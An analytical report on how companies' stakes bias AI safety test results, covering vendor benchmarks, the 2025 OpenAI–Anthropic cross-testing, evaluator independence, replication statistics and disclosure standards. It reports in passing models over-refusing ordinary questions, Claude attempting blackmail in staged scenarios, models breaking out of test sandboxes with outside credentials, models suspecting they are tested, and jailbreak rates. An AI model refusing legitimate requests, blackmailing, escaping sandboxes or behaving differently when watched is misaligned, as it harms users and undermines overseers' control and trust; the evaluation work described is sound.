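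The same reasoning applies to evidence of danger. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, models from several companies took harmful actions in staged scenarios, and Claude tried to blackmail an executive. The text, reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), argues that consistency across providers suggests a more fundamental risk than one company's approach. This is a sound argument against a company-specific explanation, but the artificial scenarios could still have prompted the behaviour in all of the models. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use.

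For the invented vendor, new scenarios and graders would add more than new models. Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation $\sigma_b$ of 3 points, a hypothetical figure. If the vendor tests $k$ models and divides them equally among $g$ independent sets of scenarios, each with its own grader, the variance of the average gain is about

$$\frac{38.5}{k} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{g}$$

Testing five models on one shared set gives a standard error of 4.1 points. Giving each model its own set reduces it to 3.1, and so does testing 100 models on a single set. With separate sets, the vendor could no longer compare the models fairly with each other, but its headline doesn't depend on that comparison.

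## Tests run by a company with a stake in the result

The hypothetical vendor sells the safety layer that it tested. It also wrote the scenarios, chose the grader and set the weights, and most of those decisions had several defensible options. A company that believes in its product will tend to pick the options that favour it, so the published result can greatly overstate how well the product works even if nobody falsified anything.

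### How an interest shapes an honest test

A weak baseline can be enough to inflate a vendor's result. If the vendor compares its layer with a model that has no instructions, the layer gets credit for gains that a few sentences of instructions might have achieved for free. Most customers already give their models some instructions.

When a vendor adjusts its product to pass the test scenarios, chance alone produces some improvement in the results. Suppose an attack works half the time, and the vendor retests after each revision until the model resists it once. Even if the first four revisions do nothing, the vendor will count $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94%, of such attacks as fixed by the fourth retest.

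A company that compares its own model with a rival's knows the best settings for its own and may leave the rival's model on default settings. If the company's model also does the grading, the self-preference described earlier can add to the advantage.

People tend to check unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 responses in each arm are harmful, and that in each arm the grader misses five of them and wrongly flags five harmless ones, so it reports 20 failures per arm. If the vendor's staff reread only the failures in the arm with the layer, they correct the five false alarms and that arm's count falls to 15. The layer now seems to have cut failures by a quarter, even though every correction was right. To avoid this, the vendor should reread random samples of passes and failures from both arms.

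The company also decides what to publish, and the selective reporting discussed earlier doesn't require a single false statement.

### Three reports and what each company sells

*Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025) describes a test of xAI's Grok 4 by SplxAI, which sells a tool for strengthening system prompts. *Introducing Lamb-Bench* (Zabihi, 2025) presents a safety ranking from Superagent, which Zabihi co-founded and runs. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compares three OpenAI models using an automated grader called EmpathyC.

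| | SplxAI | Zabihi | Keeman and Keeman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | More than 1,000 attacks | 24 models; number of tests not stated | 14 scripted conversations, 3 models |
| Repeated runs | Not stated | Not stated | 5 |
| Measure | Three scores from 0 to 100 | Average of three pass rates | Six scores and a weighted composite |
| Baseline | No system prompt, and a basic one | None; ranks models against each other | An older model |
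| Grader | Not stated | Not stated | EmpathyC |
| What the company sells | The prompt tool and a testing platform | Custom safety tests | EmpathyC |

In its headline, SplxAI announces a "total safety failure" that it then fixed. The test simulated a finance chatbot. The test's business score measures whether the chatbot follows its company's policies and stays on topic.

| Grok 4's score | No system prompt | Basic prompt | Prompt rewritten by SplxAI's tool | Gain from the tool |
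|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.30 | 90.74 | 93.60 | 2.86 |
| Safety | 0.42 | 98.81 | 100.00 | 1.19 |
| Business alignment | 0.00 | 86.18 | 98.20 | 12.02 |

The basic prompt, which SplxAI compares to what an average software company would use, accounts for 97% of the improvement in security. Readers can see this only because SplxAI published the results for the basic prompt. SplxAI reports results for GPT-4o, the rival model, only without a system prompt, so the results don't show which model is safer in ordinary use.

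SplxAI doesn't give the number of attacks behind each score. If each score is a pass rate from about 330 independent attacks, the 95% interval would be −1.2 to 6.9 points for the security gain and 8 to 16 points for the business gain. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the business gain, and tuning is a better one. SplxAI's tool rewrites the prompt and retests until the model resists the attacks that had succeeded, and the company doesn't say that the final scores came from new attacks.

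### Reading Lamb-Bench

In Lamb-Bench, an attack model that Superagent trained tries to mislead a standard agent running on each of the 24 models. Zabihi reports that no model reached 90% and tells companies that they need "additional safety layers". Zabihi also promises that a Lamb-Bench score will help them close deals faster.

The post doesn't give its sample size, but 29 of the 30 scores in its top ten are even numbers, which suggests about 50 tests per category. On that assumption, GPT-4o's 4.3-point lead over GPT-5 has a 95% interval of roughly −3 to +12 points, so it may be due to chance. Zabihi attributes the lead to GPT-5's training for coding, which supposedly made it more permissive, but the test can't support that explanation.

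The models scored lowest on data protection, averaging 57%. In one sample attack, a user gives their own social security number, asks for help with a tax return, and then asks what the number was. Many users would want the model to repeat it. A filter that removed all such numbers would score well on this test, whether or not it protected anyone.

Superagent's leaderboard page, *Lamb-Bench*, shows a failed test in which the attack agent gets a model to reveal a password. The prompt and reply are almost word for word an example from Claude Opus 4 that OpenAI had published in August 2025. The example may only illustrate the format, but it isn't evidence of what Superagent's attack model can do.

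### The EmpathyC study

Keeman and Keeman investigated users' complaints that OpenAI's newer models had lost the empathy of GPT-4o. Average empathy scores hardly differed between the models, ranging from 8.73 to 8.83 out of 10. From GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini, the score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 to 9.20, while the score for avoiding harmful advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The weighted composite did not change significantly, going from 9.07 to 9.20.

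The study is more careful than the other two reports. It analyses 70 conversation averages per model rather than 700 separate replies, although these come from only 14 scenarios. It states that no human experts checked the scores, that EmpathyC has not been independently validated, and that the results may not apply to other companies' models. It also discloses that Michael Keeman founded Keido Labs, which makes EmpathyC, and provides the scripts and settings.

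Keido sells none of the three models and says it has no financial ties to their maker, so it has no obvious reason to favour one of them. But it has an interest in showing that ordinary tests miss dangers that EmpathyC detects, and the paper recommends this kind of assessment whenever a developer replaces a model.

Some of the paper's conclusions are stronger than its data support. The most alarming, that GPT-4o failed to recognise a crisis when a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, is based on two failures in five runs of one scenario. The 95% interval for the failure rate is therefore 5% to 85%. According to the title, empathy didn't change, but a non-significant difference doesn't establish that. In the eight mental-health scenarios, empathy did differ significantly, though by only 0.12 points.

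### When a lab compares its own models with others

AI labs have a similar stake in their own safety results. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls the model its "most aligned model to date", based on its own automated audit and a comparison with its Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. That can show progress over Anthropic's other models, but not how Opus 5 compares with a rival's model.

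In a 2026 capability comparison, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 controlled simulated robot arms better than other leading models "run on the same harness" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Using one harness removes some of the differences that come with copied figures. But a harness built around the company's own models can still disadvantage the others, as happened when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models.

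### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic ran some of its internal tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI ran some of its own on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models for the other's tests, and included its own models in the tests it ran for comparison. They published separate reports on 27 August.

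In Anthropic's main test, a version of Claude Opus 4 started from 250 short instructions, invented scenarios and played the user. The scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 messages and 250 conversations of 80 messages. Claude Opus 4 also did the grading, but it didn't see which model it was grading.

Bowman and colleagues found that o3 often matched or outperformed Anthropic's models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with harmful requests, including plans for terrorist attacks. Every model showed some sycophancy, which was a concern in all but o3. However, o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of conversations, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4. Bowman and colleagues praise o4-mini as highly as o3 in their opening summary, but describe it as worse on many measures in their detailed results.

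A different automated auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, investigated each model 50 times without prepared scenarios. In those tests, o3 no longer did better than the Claude models.

OpenAI's tests covered four areas:

- **Conflicting instructions.** The Claude models were the best at obeying the system prompt when a user tried to override it.
- **Jailbreaks.** OpenAI put 60 harmful questions to each model in about 20 disguised versions. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini.
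- **Factual questions without web access.** The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more, and got more right and more wrong.
- **Scheming.** The models faced 13 scenarios that tempted them to deceive or break rules, 100 times each. The two companies' models did about equally well.

When OpenAI's staff reread the apparent jailbreak failures, they concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's own reasoning models. The grader often marked a reply as harmful when the model redirected the user instead of bluntly refusing, and this happened more with Claude. In one case, a prejudiced landlord asked how to turn away tenants without admitting why. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria to apply equally to everyone.

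The score OpenAI used magnifies grading errors because it averages only the worst 10% of results. Suppose a model never fails, but the grader wrongly gives 2% of its 1,200 replies the worst possible mark. Those 24 replies fall among the worst 120, so the score drops from 1 to 0.8.

Each company's familiarity with its own models also affected the results. Anthropic used software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with the software's tool-use format in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI left out developer messages, a separate instruction channel that Claude doesn't have. This made one test of a maths tutor more comparable, but it understated how well OpenAI's models work in practice. With a developer message, o3 scored above 0.98.

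Some of the scenarios were instead biased against the tester's own models. OpenAI's testers found the prompts for the conflicting-instructions test by attacking OpenAI's models. Suppose two models each fail on 20% of all possible prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the prompts the first model fails on, that model's recorded failure rate will be 100%, while the second's will still be 20%. OpenAI therefore said Claude's lead on this test was to be expected. Anthropic likewise designed its blackmail scenarios around weaknesses it knew Claude had.

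Both companies said they weren't aiming for exact comparisons. OpenAI warned against sweeping claims, and Anthropic said its absolute scores had no meaning because they depended on a fairly arbitrary set of instructions.

The exchange produced results that a company would be unlikely to invent for its own benefit. Anthropic rated a competitor's model as highly as its own or higher, and OpenAI's extra checking helped Claude. Each company also saw its models tested in situations that its own staff hadn't thought of. But each company chose, ran and graded its own tests, and Anthropic shared its results with OpenAI before publication to prevent misunderstandings. Each report also mentions improvements in its own company's newer model, GPT-5 for OpenAI and Claude Opus 4.1 for Anthropic.

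The companies don't seem to have repeated the exercise. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access soon after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had broken the terms of service, according to iAfrica.com's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* (2025). In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported on a second attempt. The proposed contract covered commercially available models and barred each company from keeping the other's data, according to Rai's *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (2026).

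Rai described the talks as continuing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) cited coverage saying the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests two obstacles. A lab would have to show a competitor where its model fails, and if it released the model despite a written warning, that warning could be used against it in court.

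### What medicine knows about sponsors

The 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies had favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 60% of the other studies had favourable conclusions, about 80% of the sponsored ones would.

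The usual checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of them, and better on blinding. The bias may come from decisions those checks don't cover, such as which drug to compare with and what to publish.

A 2006 review by Stephan Heres and colleagues is closer to a cross-model test because it examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. The overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug in 90% of the company-sponsored trials, so trials of the same drugs often contradicted each other.

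The effect probably has the same direction in AI safety tests, but the 1.34 can't be used as a correction factor. Drug companies have to satisfy regulators and usually register their trials in advance. AI vendors can discard unwelcome results more easily, which could make the bias larger. But some of the difference in medicine may arise because companies pay for trials of drugs that already look promising.

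A hypothetical calculation shows how much the source of a favourable report can matter. Suppose a vendor would publish one for 90% of useful layers and 60% of useless ones. A reader who starts at even odds that a layer is useful should raise that chance to 60% after seeing the vendor's report. If the report came from an independent tester who would report favourably on 80% of useful layers and only 10% of useless ones, the chance would rise to 89%.

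### When a test result becomes an advertising claim

Consumer-protection law applies to safety figures used in marketing. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" (how often the software invents seriously wrong statements) of less than one in 100,000. The investigation found that the company's figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but it agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them.

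By the rule of three, supporting the claim would have required about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe error, enough to rule out a rate above one in 100,000. People would need 25,000 hours to check that many summaries at five minutes each. An automated grader would be faster, but its error rate would have to be far below one in 100,000, or the vendor would have to correct for its errors.

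The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. The basis required depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement implies a particular level of proof, for example by saying "tests show", the company must have at least that much. The invented vendor's claim of "consistent safety gains across five leading models" suggests that tests support it, so three runs of eight scenarios might not be enough.

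In April 2025, the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said the detector was right only 53% of the time on general text, because its developers had trained it on academic writing. A larger test on academic writing would not have supported the claim. The same problem arises when a vendor tests a safety layer on one kind of scenario and advertises safety in general.

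More recent actions against AI labs are broader. The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

The FTC considers what experts expect, so industry standards could influence what evidence companies need. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own safety standards body without government oversight, as The Information reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

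### The case for testing one's own product

Some tests are difficult or impossible for anyone outside the company. A lab can examine its unreleased models and its models' private reasoning, while Anthropic had to leave out tests that relied on the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. A lab's staff also know how to run its models properly, which would have prevented many of the tool errors in the 2025 exchange. In-house testing can find weaknesses during training, when they are easier to fix, as Kumari points out. Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

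Companies sometimes publish results that go against their interests. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 reports a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour on the company's own audit. Nvidia helped the security company Gray Swan develop 12 tests for its public comparison of AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, published by UA.News, reports that the comparison ranks an Nvidia model as the most vulnerable to hidden malicious instructions, with a 94.3% chance of compromise across 15 attacks.

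A company that publishes a bad result still gets to interpret it. A version of Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful reached the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as targets. Both are good reasons for doubt, but using simulated people would be an equally good reason to doubt a reassuring score.

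A company can also benefit from reporting an older model's embarrassing results, because they make its new model look better. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and most could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

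Anthropic's other disclosure is more clearly against its interest. Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. That suspicion could explain some of the improvement. For it to explain the whole drop from 21% to 3.1%, Mythos 5.2 would have to have recognised at least 85% of the scenarios as tests and never broken out in those. Anthropic says the suspicion makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

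## Independent replication and the disclosure it needs

A buyer has less reason to worry about a vendor's stake in a result once someone without that stake has checked it. These checks range from redoing the arithmetic to designing a new test, and each kind exposes different errors.

### Three ways to check a result

The easiest check is a reproduction, in which an outsider recalculates the published figures from the vendor's saved replies and code. This can reveal arithmetic mistakes, miscounted failures and replies that the vendor dropped without saying so. It won't reveal a faulty scoring program if the outsider just reruns it. Anyone who had done that with Gringras's first version would have got the same false 48-point gap.

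An outsider can also repeat the test, keeping the scenarios, settings and grader but collecting new replies. A gain that came from a few lucky runs will probably shrink or disappear. Scenarios or a grader that favor the product will bias the second result too, so close agreement between the two results doesn't rule out that bias.

The hardest check to pass is a fresh test of the same claim, with new scenarios and a different grader.

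| Check | What is new | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Nothing | Wrong arithmetic, missing replies | Chance, poor scenarios, grader bias |
| Repeating the test | Replies | Lucky runs, later changes in a hosted model | Poor scenarios, grader bias |
| Fresh test of the claim | Replies, scenarios, grader | Tuning to the scenarios, quirks of one grader | Mistakes both testers make, such as counting every refusal as safe |

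In the terms of NIST AI 800-3, repeating the test bears on benchmark accuracy, while new scenarios are needed to learn about generalized accuracy.

If a new test changes several components and contradicts the vendor's result, any of those changes could be the reason. Gautam and colleagues treat a test with any changed component as a new instrument, and their data support this. When they allowed GPT-5 to play the user and to grade, the share of score variance linked to the model playing the user rose from 0.28 to 0.39. Unlike a grader's general strictness, that variation doesn't cancel when two models are compared. A replicator should therefore change one component at a time, starting by having a new grader score the vendor's saved replies, which takes no new runs.

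New scenarios should also come from a different kind of source. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

### How large a replication has to be

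Replicators should expect a smaller gain than the vendor published, even if the vendor made no mistakes. Suppose the invented vendor's layer really adds 3 points to model C's score, and the measured gain has a standard error of 8.5 points, the higher noise figure used earlier. If the vendor publishes only positive results, the average published gain will be about 8 points. A replicator who plans for an 8-point gain and uses 27 runs per arm will detect the true 3-point gain less than one time in five.

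A replication that finds no significant gain doesn't necessarily contradict the original. The right comparison is between the two estimates:

$$z = \frac{\hat{\delta}_1 - \hat{\delta}_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}}$$

If the replicator measures a gain of 1 point with a standard error of 2.8, the difference between the replicator's and vendor's results has $z = 0.8$, which chance could easily explain. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives a combined gain of 1.7 points, with a 95% interval from −3.5 to 6.9. The vendor's result has little effect on this combined estimate, and it should get even less weight if the vendor would have kept a bad result private.

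### Developers' scores and Epoch AI's

A capability test offers a useful analogy. Epoch AI, a research group, ran GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, on one model from each of eight developers and compared its scores with the published ones.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
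| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI divided each difference by its own standard error and found no significant gap, with p-values from 0.32 to 0.95. It concluded that systematic overstatement is rare.

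The method can detect only large overstatements, because a difference would have to exceed about 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, to be significant. The pattern across models is also less reassuring than the separate tests. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch AI's. This count excludes Mistral's published score, which came from another evaluator that Mistral endorsed. The seven scores are 1.1 points higher on average, with an interval of 0.2 to 2.1 by the method used earlier for the five invented gains. Developers may have chosen slightly better settings for their own models, or Epoch AI's set-up may slightly lower every model's score, but neither would matter much to a buyer.

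This good record may not carry over to safety tests. Other testers can get GPQA's questions, and each question has one correct answer, so they could easily catch a developer who exaggerated. The hypothetical vendor wrote its own scenarios and chose a grader that has to make judgements.

### What makes a tester independent

An outside tester can be independent in some respects but not others. The main respects are who pays, who controls publication, who chooses the test, and how much the tester can see.

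Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But METR uses model access and tokens that the companies supply for evaluations, research and engineering, so a company could still make its work harder by withdrawing them. OpenAI, by contrast, offers to pay all its outside assessors whatever they find, although some decline, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Assessors who want another contract still have a reason to soften their criticism.

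Control over publication varies more. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR but removed nothing, and that they kept all their conclusions. An unused veto still affects the evidence, because the public would probably never see a review that a company had blocked.

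| Outside check | Payment from the company | Control over publication | What the testers could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | None | Anthropic could veto or redact | Anthropic's internal risk report |
| METR's new arrangement with Anthropic | None | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings on risk | Internal systems, but not model architecture or customer data |
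| OpenAI's pre-release testers | Offered to all | OpenAI must approve publication | Early models, some with fewer safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | DeepMind's staff wrote the reports | The model through an API, with safety filters off |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that, under a new arrangement, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space and can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. Those on the lowest tier of access carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. CNA also reports that experts are concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers.

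Testers who choose their own methods still aren't fully independent if the company interprets the results. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind's testers chose their own methods, but the company's experts then rated how severe the harmful outputs were. A tester who uses only the public version of a product can publish without anyone's permission, but can't see unreleased models or internal records.

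### The speed of Anthropic's research

METR used its access to internal documents to find a problem that no rerun would have exposed. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the pace of its research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the doubling threshold mattered because Anthropic planned to have tighter security and monitoring in place by the time AI let it make two years of progress in one.

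The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two and a statement that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in that version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with that number, but few readers would have guessed from it how close the number was to the threshold.

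METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models at the time was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. According to NDTV, METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

METR's own estimate is uncertain. Most of its team thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave a factor of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't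 try the unreleased models.

Outsiders can't reproduce METR's estimate. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up.

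Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. Companies rarely make standardized claims that an auditor could verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. On this view, when experts give a verdict without their evidence, other researchers have little to correct or build on.

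### Two public rankings

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI compared the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. It made 1,500 attacks on each model across five areas of serious misuse, assembling 1,000 at random and 500 with expert guidance. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks |
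|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Chance can't explain gaps this large, but the totals depend on the mix of attacks. On Grok, 77% of the expert-guided attacks produced a universal jailbreak, compared with 6% of the random ones. If the 1,500 attacks were independent, the failure rate for the two models with no failures would be below 0.2%. The real bound is looser because FAR.AI built the attacks from a shared collection of about 60 known techniques, so they aren't fully independent. FAR.AI says that finding no failures doesn't certify that a model is secure.

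FAR.AI has no model to sell, but the Future of Life Institute lists it among the outside testers of GPT-5, made by OpenAI, one of the companies FAR.AI ranked. That doesn't show that FAR.AI favoured OpenAI's later model, and Anthropic's model did equally well. FAR.AI showed the findings to all the companies before publication so that they could correct errors. Its public report leaves out details that could help attackers, so another group could repeat the general approach but not the exact test. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which the July results don't cover.

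The security company Gray Swan published its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. Nvidia helped to develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, but its own model still came last on hidden malicious instructions. OpenAI has used Gray Swan's testing platform for GPT-5.

If the 15 attacks behind that model's 94.3% figure were independent, a success rate of only about 17% per attack would produce the same figure. Before comparing Gray Swan's figures with anyone else's, a buyer should ask how many attempts each one represents and how wide its interval is. The buyer should also ask what rules apply when Gray Swan works for a company it ranks.

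### What a stranger needs to repeat a test

Most of what a replicator needs is already in the vendor's files.

| What to disclose | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the models and the safety layer, with test dates | A changed product looks like a failed replication |
| Temperature, system prompt, length limits and surrounding software | The replicator measures a different failure rate |
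| The scenarios, or a held-out set of the same kind | Nobody can judge what the test covers |
| The grader's model, version, prompt and rubric, and the same for any model playing the user | Differences in grading look like differences in safety |
| Every reply from every run, including errors and exclusions | Nobody can regrade the replies or find a scoring mistake |
| Failures and total responses for each model and arm | Nobody can calculate an interval |

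Missing figures can make a claim impossible to assess. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 16 published claims about models compressed to make them cheaper to run. Five could not be assessed with the audit's pre-registered calculation, four of them because the sample size, the baseline or the numbers behind a chart were missing. One of these claims had an estimated sample of 728, close to the 742 that the calculation would have required, but lacked a baseline for comparison. According to the audit, such a claim may well be true even though nobody can check it.

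Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about leading AI models and found only one measure for which a company gave both the exact number of harmful results and the exact total. None of the disclosures reported how strongly repeated responses were correlated.

Anthropic's disclosure for Claude 2 shows why exact counts aren't always enough. Four of 328 held-out prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in total, and didn't say how many of those were harmful. If it flagged a prompt whenever any of the five was harmful, then between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. A customer who wants to know how often users will see a harmful reply needs the rate per response.

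Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, completed for each model and type of harm. Its fields include the unit of analysis, exact counts, responses per prompt and their correlation, an exact confidence interval, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect, and the strongest claim the design supports.

Two other fields record how often the same procedure finds harm in a model known to be unsafe and how often it finds harm in an acceptable one. Without those rates, a buyer can't tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the test rarely finds harm in any model.

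SimpleAudit, by Gautam and colleagues, includes a control of this kind, which compares three models with copies whose refusal behaviour was removed. With their strongest local grader and simulated user, a randomly chosen run of each intact model scored higher than a randomly chosen run of its altered copy at least 98% of the time. This shows that the test can detect a large difference in safety, but not that it would detect the smaller improvement a safety layer might bring.

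Kaur suggests that companies already have the data for the template. They do have the counts and intervals, but a company without a known unsafe model would have to obtain or build one, and measuring performance on new kinds of attack takes further tests. A small vendor could start with the counts. Gautam and colleagues go further, releasing their code, fixed settings, scenarios, raw outputs and analysis scripts, and stating which conclusions the scores support.

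### Keeping some of the questions secret

Publishing every scenario makes replication easier, but it also helps vendors tune their products to the test, and some prompts could help people do harm.

A vendor could randomly divide its scenarios, publish half and give the other half to an outside group. Suppose a later version of the layer reduces failures by 16 percentage points on the public half but only 4 on the secret half. If the difference is larger than chance would explain, the vendor has probably tuned the layer to the published scenarios. The vendor can also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret half before anyone runs the test. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and changing even one word would produce a different code.

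Every test through an API sends the questions to the company that runs the model, so secret questions don't automatically stay secret. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic says its outside evaluators use settings under which it doesn't retain prompts or replies. Kaur recommends that independent bodies hold the secret questions and control access to them. Readers would then have to trust those bodies, since they couldn't inspect the questions.

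### Trusted auditors and assurance levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors examine confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, as financial auditors do. They define four assurance levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

- **Level 1** corresponds to the best current practice. The authors recommend it as a baseline for all companies with models close to the leading edge.
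- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information, relies less on the company's own statements and looks at risks across the whole company. It is a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **Levels 3 and 4** aren't yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Even the best audit available today therefore can't exclude the possibility that a company has deceived its auditor.

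Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. An audit's findings would expire when the assumptions behind them no longer held, for example after a major change to the model. The company's board and in some cases regulators would get the full report, while the public might see only a redacted version. Several contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from the proposal.

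Audits can also show how a company responds to criticism. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February risk report, so it published both its original review of part of the report and an updated one, with an appendix listing the differences.

When a test is impractical to repeat, outsiders can only review its method. When OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss, it wanted to know how dangerous someone could make the model through further training. Few outside groups could afford to run that experiment, so OpenAI asked them to review its methods and results instead. It recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others. Reviewers can find a weak design or an overstated conclusion this way, but they don't produce new data.

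A smaller audit than that would be enough to test the invented vendor's main claim. A university group could do it with the safety layer, API access and a few hundred new scenarios, provided that the vendor had no veto over the result.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for those providers to show they comply. Providers that decline to sign, as Meta did, must still meet the Act's requirements but can do so by other means.

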